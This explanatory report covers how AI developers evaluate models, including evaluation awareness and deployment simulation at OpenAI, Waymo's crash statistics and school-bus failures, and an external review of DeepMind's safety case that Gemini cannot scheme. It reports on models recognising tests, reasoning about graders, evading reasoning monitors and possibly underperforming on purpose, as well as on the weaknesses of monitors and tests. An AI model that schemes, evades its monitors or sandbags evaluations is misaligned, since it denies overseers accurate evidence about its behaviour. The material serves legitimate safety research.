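Building a test from real conversations should also make it harder for the model to recognise as a test. To check this, Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model a complete record and asked whether it came from real use or a test. They also used AI monitors to search the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being evaluated, and for *metagaming*, any reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade it. In the table, *scheming*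 means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend, and AIME is a mathematics competition.

| Source | Labelled a test | Reasoning mentions being evaluated | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
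| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The simulated conversations closely resemble real ones on the first measure, while the traditional tests are easy to recognise. The detector also labelled two further sets of OpenAI's private test questions as "test" in 98.9% and 99.5% of cases. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py", explain much of this. Many of the real conversations the detector mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

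The comparison has two limits. First, OpenAI says many of its safety tests already use real conversations, so the figures near 100% do not describe all of its testing. Second, the simulated conversations in this experiment came from GPT-5.2 itself. When a developer simulates a new model's release, the earlier replies in each conversation come from an older model, and the experiment did not test whether the new model would notice the difference in style.

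A language model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it, unlike Volkswagen's defeat device, which switched the emission controls when it recognised one. The detector recognised every SWE-bench record when asked, yet the model never mentioned a safety evaluation in its reasoning while working on those tasks. To show that awareness affects behaviour, researchers have to change what the model believes about its situation and see whether it then behaves differently.

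Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared safety tests with real use for agents that come across warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six models they studied behaved worse in the tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of what Volkswagen's cars did. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose shifted the results substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. An agent might ignore a warning because it thinks the test is about persistence.

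This suggests that what a model thinks the test measures affects its behaviour more than whether it recognises a test. However, the first result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models may already have recognised the evaluation. In that case, telling them about it gave them no new information and so no reason to change their behaviour.

Other evidence suggests that awareness does sometimes affect results. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that awareness had already influenced some tests of whether models behave as intended. The monitors used by Williams and colleagues also rated how much metagaming had affected each decision, from 0 to 100. The ratings averaged 51 in the tests for scheming and 73 in those for reward hacking, but less than 0.1 in real use. They are weaker evidence than an experiment because they rely on one AI model's interpretation of another's reasoning.

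The problem has become more pressing with newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for two models released in November, found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but performed similarly on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that tests become more misleading as awareness grows, so similar scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground. That may be right, but it is uncertain whether the tests make models look better or worse than they are, since the models that Hsu and Arnesen studied looked worse in tests than in use.

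GPT-6.2 Astra was also better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This directly affects deployment simulation, where the category "fabricated facts", for example, covers claims that the model presents as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise. If a model's reasoning stops revealing such behaviour, the graders will miss it in both the simulation and real use, and the forecasts could look accurate even as the behaviour becomes more common.

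### Simulated tools for coding agents

A chatbot's next reply often depends only on the conversation, but an agent's next step may also depend on files, websites and other programs, which it can use hundreds of times in a single task. Researchers cannot easily recreate all of these as they were during the original task. They also cannot safely connect an unreleased agent to live systems, because it might leak information or damage files.

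Williams and colleagues used another language model to play the part of the tools. When the agent runs a command, the *tool simulator* writes the response it would probably have received. The researchers tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. They found that the simulator needed several aids to be convincing:

- the record of the original task, so that an identical command can get an identical result
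- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands safely
- a searchable collection of past commands and responses
- access to network services that lets it read but not change anything

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of a task and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, the latter being no better than guessing. The rates of misbehaviour in simulated GPT-5.4 tasks were also close to those in real ones.

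The 49.5% may somewhat overstate how realistic the simulator is. The researchers improved the simulator's instructions over eight rounds against the same kind of detector that produced the final figure. They strengthened the detector in alternate rounds, which reduces the risk that the simulator had only learned its weaknesses, but a more capable model might still detect the difference. The first of the simulator's aids also becomes less useful when a new agent takes a very different route from the old one. Those cases may matter most, because a new kind of misbehaviour can begin with a step that the old agent never took.

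OpenAI has continued to use the method for its coding agents, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misbehaviour this way. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the simulation covered more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, and GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. If the flags depended on reading the models' reasoning, part of the drop could be due to misbehaviour that the monitors missed.

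### Public conversations for outside auditors

Outside researchers cannot normally run these simulations because, as OpenAI acknowledges, AI companies usually cannot share their users' private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore tried a public substitute, WildChat. Its makers collected the conversations in 2023 and 2024 by offering people free use of ChatGPT if they agreed to the release of anonymised transcripts.

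OpenAI's GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. Forecasts from WildChat were also right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. An auditor could use WildChat to notice that one kind of misbehaviour is far more common than another, but would often be wrong about whether a new model was an improvement.

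Companies also don't usually publish their models' full reasoning, which makes auditing harder. When the graders couldn't see that reasoning, the average error for dishonesty and similar behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though chance could explain the difference. WildChat may suit OpenAI's models unusually well, since its users were talking to ChatGPT. Nobody has yet shown that WildChat predicts the behaviour of other companies' models, or of agents.

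A company could also give auditors access to its own evidence. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week trial in which staff from Transluce, a research organisation, would work inside OpenAI. They planned to examine how well the company's tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking, and to publish their own conclusions. This could give outsiders better evidence than WildChat does, but only if the company agrees to it.

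### Rare harms and new abilities

OpenAI says its simulations cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Suppose a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a one in ten chance of containing at least one case. If people held 100 million conversations a day with the model, the same failure would occur about ten times a day.

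The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. It found none in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, and Williams and colleagues calculate that any new kind is therefore unlikely to occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 conversations. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample on average. The calculation assumes that the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times, which is hard to verify for misbehaviour that nobody has thought of.

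Researchers could look for rare failures by simulating more of the conversations where they are likely. Suppose all the failures in the example above occur in one risky type of conversation, which makes up 0.1% of the total. The failure rate within that type is then 1 in 10,000, so a million simulated conversations of that type would contain about 100 failures. Multiplying the measured rate by 0.1% gives the rate for all conversations. This works only if the researchers know which conversations are risky, because failures outside the chosen type would still be very hard to detect.

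Reweighting cannot help with situations that never appear in the old conversations. If a new model can make payments and the old one could not, no old conversation contains a request to pay someone. People may also trust a more capable model with tasks they would not have given its predecessor. Williams and colleagues studied GPT-5 models that followed one another within months, and they caution that their results do not show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

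OpenAI therefore uses the method alongside others. Its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) also lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, and audits in which people or software try to provoke misbehaviour. An auditor can invent a conversation about payments before any customer has had one, but this would not show how often any failure it exposed will happen.

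## Driverless cars: approval for stated operating conditions

Developers of driverless cars cannot test every road and every kind of weather, so they state in advance the conditions in which a car may drive itself, called its *operational design domain*. J3016, a standard from the engineering standards body SAE, defines the term as the operating conditions for which a driving system is specifically designed. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, adds that these can include weather, place and time of day, as well as road or traffic features that must be present or absent. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that works only within a defined area, in daylight, at up to 25 mph.

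Most real domains need a longer description. The 2023 standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, gives developers a common set of headings for writing one. The headings cover fixed features, such as zones, road surfaces and junctions, and changing ones, such as weather, light, other road users and the car's data connection.

The standard is mainly for cars at SAE's Levels 3 and 4. A Level 3 car may prompt a person to take over, while a Level 4 car has to do all the driving within its domain and stop safely by itself if something goes wrong. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, describes its cars as Level 4.

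A car's operational design domain lists the conditions engineers designed it to drive in, which may be broader than the conditions it was tested in. If the domain includes rain at night but nearly all the test miles were dry, the car can have an accident in rain at night without leaving its domain. A failure in service can therefore mean that the car was outside its domain, or that it had not been properly tested in some of the conditions within it.

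### An example domain and a trip that leaves it

The table describes an invented domain for a driverless taxi.

| Condition | Allowed | How the car checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Mapped streets in one city | Compares its position with the map |
| Roads | Speed limit up to 35 mph, no freeways | Reads the limit from the map |
| Rain | Up to 5 mm an hour | Rain sensor and weather service |
| Snow, ice or standing water | None | Cameras and temperature sensor |
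| Light | Day, or night with street lighting | Cameras |
| Connection | Working link to remote staff | Tests the link every second |

Under guidance from the University of York, developers have to demonstrate that a car approved for a domain like this drives safely while the conditions hold, detects when they stop holding, and then reaches a safe state. To reach that state, the car can hand control to a human driver or enter a *minimum risk condition*, which usually means stopping somewhere out of the way.

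Suppose a passenger gets into a driverless car while rain is falling at 2 mm an hour. Ten minutes later the rain reaches 6 mm an hour, which is above the limit and puts the trip outside the domain. Nobody in the car can take over, so it successfully carries out its fallback by slowing down, turning into a side street, parking and telling the passenger that another vehicle is coming.

On a dry morning, the same taxi approaches a school bus that has stopped to let children on. Every condition in the table is met, so the domain limits don't trigger a fallback, even if the car's software handles school buses badly.

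### The rule of three

The most direct evidence that a car is safe within its domain is a long record of driving there without serious harm. Suppose every mile carries the same small chance, p, of a death, independently of all the others. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np). The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

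e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

This is the *rule of three*. If no event occurs in n trials, the event's rate is probably no higher than about 3/n.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used this reasoning to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show that its rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to travel 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

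A fleet twice as safe as human drivers could still fail this test. It would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and would have only a 22% chance of having none. After one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because it requires about 96 deaths.

Injuries are much more common. In 2013, 77 were reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a rate no higher than that. The statistical case for driverless cars is therefore based mostly on injuries.

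### Roads outside the sample

The rule of three bounds the death rate only for the mix of conditions in which the cars drove. Suppose a fleet completes 275 million miles without a death, 270 million of them on city streets and 5 million on freeways. The upper bound for freeways alone is 3 ÷ 5 million, or 60 deaths per 100 million miles, about 55 times the human average. The freeway rate is probably far lower, but 5 million miles are too few to show it. If the fleet has never driven in snow, the rule gives no bound for snow. Driving another 275 million miles on the same city streets would not lower the freeway bound or provide one for snow.

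The calculation also assumes that the fleet is one unchanging system, although developers regularly replace its software. It further assumes that failures are independent, which may not be true when every car runs the same program and faces the same emergency on the same day.

### How Waymo matches the human comparison

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. That is almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation, but Waymo says on its safety data page that this is still too few miles to judge fatal crashes in the areas where it drives. It instead compares its rates of less severe crashes with those of human drivers.

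Crash rates vary so much from place to place that a national average would be a poor comparison. To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo's researchers start with police-reported crashes and total mileage in the counties where its cars operate, keeping only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. They then reweight the rate so that each part of a city counts in proportion to the miles Waymo drives there. For crashes with any injury, they also raise the human rate to account for the 32% that, by an official estimate, are not reported to the police. They count Waymo's own crashes regardless of who was at fault.

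The table shows crashes with any reported injury, per million miles.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Matched human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

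Waymo's rate is fairly similar everywhere, but the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Much of the variation in the last column therefore comes from differences in the human rate. The San Francisco cars would show a reduction of 66% instead of 90% if they were compared with Phoenix's human drivers.

Driverless cars had 55 fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death than expected at the human crash rate, a 95% reduction. That implies about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. A count this small could be low by chance, but even if the expected number for driverless cars were 9, the reduction would still be about 85%.

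Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. These include crashes in which another driver hits a Waymo from behind.

### Criticisms of the comparison

The comparison matches location well but not time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, and the human mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for the hour. The comparison understates the safety of its taxis if they do more late-night driving than other cars, and overstates it if they do less. The reductions are so large that this is unlikely to reverse the result.

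The correction for unreported crashes raises the human injury rate by almost half. But without it the overall reduction would still be about 74%, and Waymo doesn't apply it to the figures for serious injuries and airbags.

Another objection is that the "human drivers" in the comparison include drunk drivers and people in old cars. Waymo replies that the comparison is meant to show its effect on the roads as they are. It also cites insurance research with the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference. Nobody has made an equally good comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because no one knows how many miles they drive.

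Waymo's taxis are also sometimes empty, so their crashes can injure fewer people. But crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off were also less common, by 82%, and Waymo's airbags work whether or not anyone is inside.

Waymo analyses its own record, but this is less of a problem because outsiders can check it. The company publishes its crash list and mileage, and federal rules require it to report the crashes. Journals have also reviewed the method, most recently for *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered the first 56.7 million miles.

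Even so, the transport journalist Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. The most convincing version of this complaint is that crashes are only part of what people mean by safe driving, which is a problem of construct validity. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. The figures include these incidents only if there is a collision. The comparison also leaves out crashes that a Waymo helped to cause without contact, because police records also omit vehicles that were not touched.

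Before Waymo releases each new configuration of its system, it makes a safety case, a written argument with supporting evidence that its cars are safe enough. It does not present the comparison as proof of this.

### Passing stopped school buses

In most US states, including Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing red lights while children get on or off. Waymo's cars were programmed to follow this rule, but in the autumn of 2025 some of them stopped and then drove on too early.

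Waymo explained the cause in a filing to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had features to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off to clear the road.

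Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the release reached most of the fleet. Police issued 12 citations over the following weeks, though no car hit anyone. Waymo installed a fix in all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and in December it formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles.

The millions of miles driven before the August release provided no evidence about this fault, because it first appeared in that release. Crash statistics could not reveal it afterwards either, because there were no collisions.

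The school district in Austin documented 19 violations, one of them while a student was crossing the street. It asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could ensure that its cars would obey the law. In effect, the district wanted narrower operating conditions until there was better evidence. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the recall, it promised to keep analysing its cars' performance and making necessary fixes.

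The correction did not end the violations. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", according to preliminary findings from the US accident investigation agency (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, which suggests that many human drivers would have made the same mistake.

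This time the software acted cautiously, but a person gave it the wrong answer. A test of the software alone would have missed this failure, much as tests of medical chatbots alone missed what happened when patients used them. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes a further case on 25 March. Koopman had already concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully solve the problem.

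In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the company's software fix for school bus violations was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. Waymo says it has had no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

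Most of the incidents came after the correction, so the problem continued, but the correction may still have made incidents less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the correction, and NHTSA then had much longer to collect cases. If there were 40 incidents in those two months and 60 in the next twelve, most would have come after the correction even though the monthly number fell from 20 to 5. The total count is hidden in the public filing, so outsiders cannot calculate the real change, and even a monthly figure would need adjusting for fleet size.

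These failures happened within the stated operating conditions. The January case took place on an ordinary Austin street in clear, dry daylight, and Waymo had designed its cars to stop for school buses. Whatever tests the company ran on the August release, they did not cover this situation well enough. A better test would not have been especially expensive. If a car completed 3,000 varied encounters with stopped buses without a violation, the rule of three would put its rate of illegal passing at no more than about one in 1,000 encounters. A developer could stage or simulate many of these encounters, as long as the remote assistants took part.

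### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and stayed there, which added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service.

Waymo later explained that its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm what the sensors detected. With so many lights out at once, the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and the cars waited.

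An invented example shows how this can happen without a fault in any individual car. Suppose 500 taxis each meet a dark traffic light every two minutes and ask for help at one in ten of them. That makes 25 requests a minute. If each takes half a minute to answer, keeping up requires 12 or 13 assistants working without a pause. With only ten on duty, the queue keeps growing. A test with one car and one dark light would not reveal this shortage, because an assistant would always be free.

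Waymo had therefore designed for a dark traffic light, but hundreds of them at once overwhelmed its remote help. Whether a city-wide power cut was inside the domain depends on how the domain was written. A domain that mentions only single junctions leaves the question open, while one that requires a prompt answer from remote staff would exclude an outage like this one. In the second case, the cars also needed a better fallback. One stationary taxi is a minor nuisance, but many stopped at junctions can block a fire engine, so stopping may not be a minimum risk condition for a fleet even if it is for a single car.

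The power cut also shows why miles are sometimes the wrong unit for measuring test evidence. The cars encountered thousands of dark traffic lights that evening, which is plenty of evidence about how they handle such lights, but it was only one trial of a city-wide power cut.

### Changing the domain after a failure

When a failure reveals a gap in the evidence, the developer can restrict the car's operating conditions while engineers work on the software. Waymo did this after finding that its cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. As an interim remedy, it tightened the weather limits on its operations and updated its maps, according to a 2026 NHTSA recall document. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reports that the company suspended its Bay Area service in November during heavy rain and flooding.

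A restriction does little good if the developer lifts it too early. In 2026, Waymo limited freeway driving after problems around construction zones, and in June it decided on a recall. A report filed with NHTSA shows that Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returning cars to freeways on 25 June. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the company linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Waymo's 95% reduction in serious crashes could not have shown whether the cars were ready to return, because that figure excludes freeways.

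## Google DeepMind's scheming safety case: what the tests were said to prove

Some AI companies have begun to write safety cases for their language models, as Waymo does for its cars. Each one links a claim to evidence through an argument, in a stated context and under stated assumptions. Suppose a hospital wants to rely on a sepsis alert tool. Its *claim* might be that the tool catches at least 60% of sepsis cases. The *context* is one emergency department, one software version and one alert threshold. The *evidence* is three months of the tool's scores, which staff never saw. The *argument* gives the reason the evidence supports the claim, for instance that future patients will resemble those in the trial. One *assumption* is that the laboratory will keep returning blood tests as quickly as it does now.

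A *defeater* is a recorded reason to doubt part of the case, such as a plan to move the laboratory to another site. The authors can answer it with new evidence, narrow the claim so that it no longer matters, or estimate the remaining risk and explain why they accept it. Good cases normally have defeaters, but a case cannot support a decision while serious ones remain open.

### An argument from inability

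In May 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case about *scheming*, in which an AI system pursues hidden goals while appearing to comply. It is hard to show that a model has no such goals, so the researchers assumed that it might and argued that it lacked the abilities to act on them. The argument has two premises, as Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*:

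- To cause severe harm, a scheming model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic *situational awareness*, the ability to work out and use facts about its own situation.
- The model lacks at least one of these.

If both premises are true, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind based the first premise on an analysis of three threats, which Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists as sabotage of code, research and decisions. It also argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill to do the same. The second premise relies on tests. The case concerned models used inside the company, and DeepMind expected it to hold for "immediate successors" within four months.

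The tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro appear in Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). In each of five stealth tests, the model had to reach an objective without making an overseer suspicious, and the testers compared its score with people's. Most of the eleven awareness tests checked whether the model would notice that a setting was limiting it and change that setting. The harness let the model reason step by step and reflect on its work.

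Gemini failed all 50 attempts at each of eight awareness tests, which by the rule of three is still compatible with a success rate of about 6%. Its best result on the other three awareness tests was 42%. It rarely succeeded in three of the stealth tests, but scored about 44% and 35% in the other two, similar to people. Google concluded that the model did not have enough of both abilities to threaten human control. An outside group tested a later preview version and found it about as capable of scheming as other models, and not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm.

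### The external review

Stephen Barrett of Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce led the review, which appeared in April 2026. His co-authors included researchers from City St George's, University of London, and SaferAI. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method from safety-critical engineering that one of the six, Robin Bloomfield, had helped develop. They first read the case separately to avoid groupthink, then checked each step of the argument and listed its defeaters, or reasons to doubt it. They also wrote three *counter-cases*, structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion.

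The reviewers assessed each claim by asking how much more likely the test results would be if it were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini could not reliably do what the tests required, but only weak support for the stronger claim that it would lack the relevant stealth and awareness in deployment.

The first counter-case explains much of that difference. Nine of the eleven awareness tests check the same ability, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. A model could also fail the tests because it gives up too early or uses tools badly, even if it understands its situation. Evaluation awareness makes deliberate underperformance possible, and DeepMind took no measures to detect it. The tests mainly examined the model itself, but a deployed system also includes memory, tools, monitors and people, which can supply information that the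 model had to find alone in the tests.

The second counter-case concerns human oversight. DeepMind compared AI systems with employees but did not say who would check the AI's work or how quickly they could intervene. An AI can also produce work faster than people can review it. The reviewers cite two cases in which ordinary oversight of people failed without anyone using stealth: a faulty CrowdStrike update that disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 2012.

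The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike examples are weaker than they look. Both were accidents, so they show that oversight can miss an honest mistake, but they don't show that a schemer wouldn't need stealth. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold, which was $1 billion for financial losses. Knight Capital lost less than half of that. CrowdStrike's damage exceeded it, with estimated losses of about $2 billion or more in the UK alone, so that example counts against DeepMind's supporting claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.

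In the third counter-case, the reviewers argue that product tests are not enough, because safety also depends on the organisation behind the product. A company has to control changes to the system, protect its tests from tampering and give someone the authority to stop a release. Aviation and nuclear regulators expect evidence of these measures as well as product tests.

### Doubts about human baselines and thresholds

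Testers need a threshold to conclude that a model lacks an ability. For stealth, DeepMind used human scores, which it said readers should take "with a pinch of salt" because there were few participants and their results were noisy. For awareness, it chose pass marks that it called "somewhat arbitrary".

A small human baseline can make it hard to tell how a model compares with people. Suppose ten people try a stealth test and four succeed. The success rate among people like them could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so a model that succeeds 44% of the time might be much worse than people at this task, or much better.

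In two of the five stealth tests, the comparison with people went against DeepMind's claim, according to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the reviewers. DeepMind claimed only that the model was less stealthy than the most skilled humans, and a few participants may fall well short of that level, so these results do not refute the claim. If so, however, the baseline does not measure how stealthy the most skilled humans are, and nobody can say how far below them the model was.

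The right pass mark for awareness depends on the oversight in the deployment context, which DeepMind had not described in detail. Even a model that succeeded only 42% of the time would have a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. If staff reliably noticed failed attempts, they would probably stop the model after the first one, but otherwise it could keep trying until it succeeded.

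### Evidence for one version and the next

In the third counter-case, the reviewers warn that safety evidence for version X provides "no guarantee for version X+δ", where δ is any change. AI companies often update their models between major releases. To apply a test result to an updated model, a company needs *configuration management*, which means recording exactly what it tested, controlling every change, and repeating tests when a change might matter.

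Barrett and colleagues define a configuration by its model version, harness and set of permissions. Giving the same model access to more files therefore creates a new configuration, and results from the old one may not apply.

Google's conclusion in *Gemini 2.5* covers more model versions than were tested. According to the report, Google ran the stealth and awareness tests on the preview version labelled 03-25, and outside testers used version 05-06. The conclusion covers every version up to 06-17. The versions may have been very similar, but the March results cannot show that. Someone would have to compare the versions and explain why the differences do not matter.

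The reviewers found no measurable condition attached to the four-month limit on DeepMind's safety case, so the limit does not fill this gap. A single training run could change a model greatly within a week. The case also relies on the model lacking certain abilities, and developers are working to improve some of them, such as planning and situational awareness, because they make an assistant more useful.

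Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days before the review, requires a full assessment of a new version if it is materially more capable and Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. The November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro gave only the first condition, so the newer rule requires fewer full assessments.

Under the rule, Google sensibly compares each new version with the last one that had a full assessment, rather than with the version just before it. Suppose a company retests after any gain of 5 points, and six updates each add 4 points. It would never retest if it compared neighbouring versions, even though the score would rise by 24 points in total. With Google's method, it would retest after the second update.

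But the comparison relies largely on general benchmarks, and a model's stealth might improve without a matching rise in those scores. Google says it may also run lighter versions of its safety tests to check for this. The rule covers versions of the model, so a company that followed it would need another way to decide when new tools or permissions require a retest.

### What DeepMind claimed for the case

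DeepMind had already listed many of the reviewers' doubts. It acknowledged that the stealth tests might be too hard or too specific, that better prompting or a better harness might reveal more ability, and that companies might oversee AI systems less closely than they oversee employees. It considered these possible weaknesses important but expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers replied that DeepMind had neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why that risk was acceptable.

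The reviewers judged DeepMind's safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one. In September 2025, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* described its thresholds for the risk of scheming as "exploratory and intended for illustration only". Two months later, Google called research on these tests "nascent" and said that it did not tie the tests to explicit criteria for accepting risk. Some of the criticism was therefore stricter than DeepMind's own use of the case required. The reviewers partly acknowledge this, saying the gaps reflect the whole field. They also praise DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument.

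The criticism became more relevant in April 2026, when Google made stealth and awareness a "Tracked Capability Level". A model that reaches none of the framework's capability levels now counts as an acceptable risk. If a model reaches the stealth and awareness level, Google assesses the remaining risk before releasing it or using it in high-risk ways internally. However, the framework requires a safety case only for its higher, "critical" levels.

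DeepMind clarified its main claim for the reviewers before they began. It also had a chance to comment on a draft of the review. The published review contains no reply from DeepMind to the findings.

### Why inability may carry over, and what ends it

An argument that a model is safe because it behaves well depends on how the model responds to its users, its task and any sign that it is being tested, all of which can change between a test and deployment. An argument that it is safe because it lacks the ability to scheme depends less on these. Someone who cannot read Russian, for example, cannot read a secret letter in Russian, whatever their motives. DeepMind's testers told the model to pursue the hidden objective, so a failure was evidence about its skill, provided that it was really trying.

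But a translation app would let the first person read the letter at once. In the same way, a new tool can give a model an ability that it lacked in the test. Better prompting can reveal one that was there all along. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a test result depends on the testers' method and scoring as well as on the model. The effect of a clean result can be written as:

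odds of a dangerous ability after the test = odds before × (1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀).

Here q₁ is the chance that the method draws out the ability from a model that has it, and q₀ is the chance of a false alarm from a model that lacks it. Suppose the model is equally likely to have or lack the ability before the test, and false alarms never happen. If the method works on 90% of capable models, a clean result lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to about 9%. If it works on only 20% of them, the probability falls only to about 44%. Repeating the test 50 times with the same poor prompt may add very little, because the prompt could fail for the same reason every time. An inability argument is therefore only as strong as the evidence that the testers' method works on models that have the ability.

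The argument can also fail as models get stronger. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven awareness tests and one of four stealth tests, but still judged the model to be below the threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google later reported further gains for Gemini 3.1 Pro without giving details, and said the model was too inconsistent to reach the threshold.

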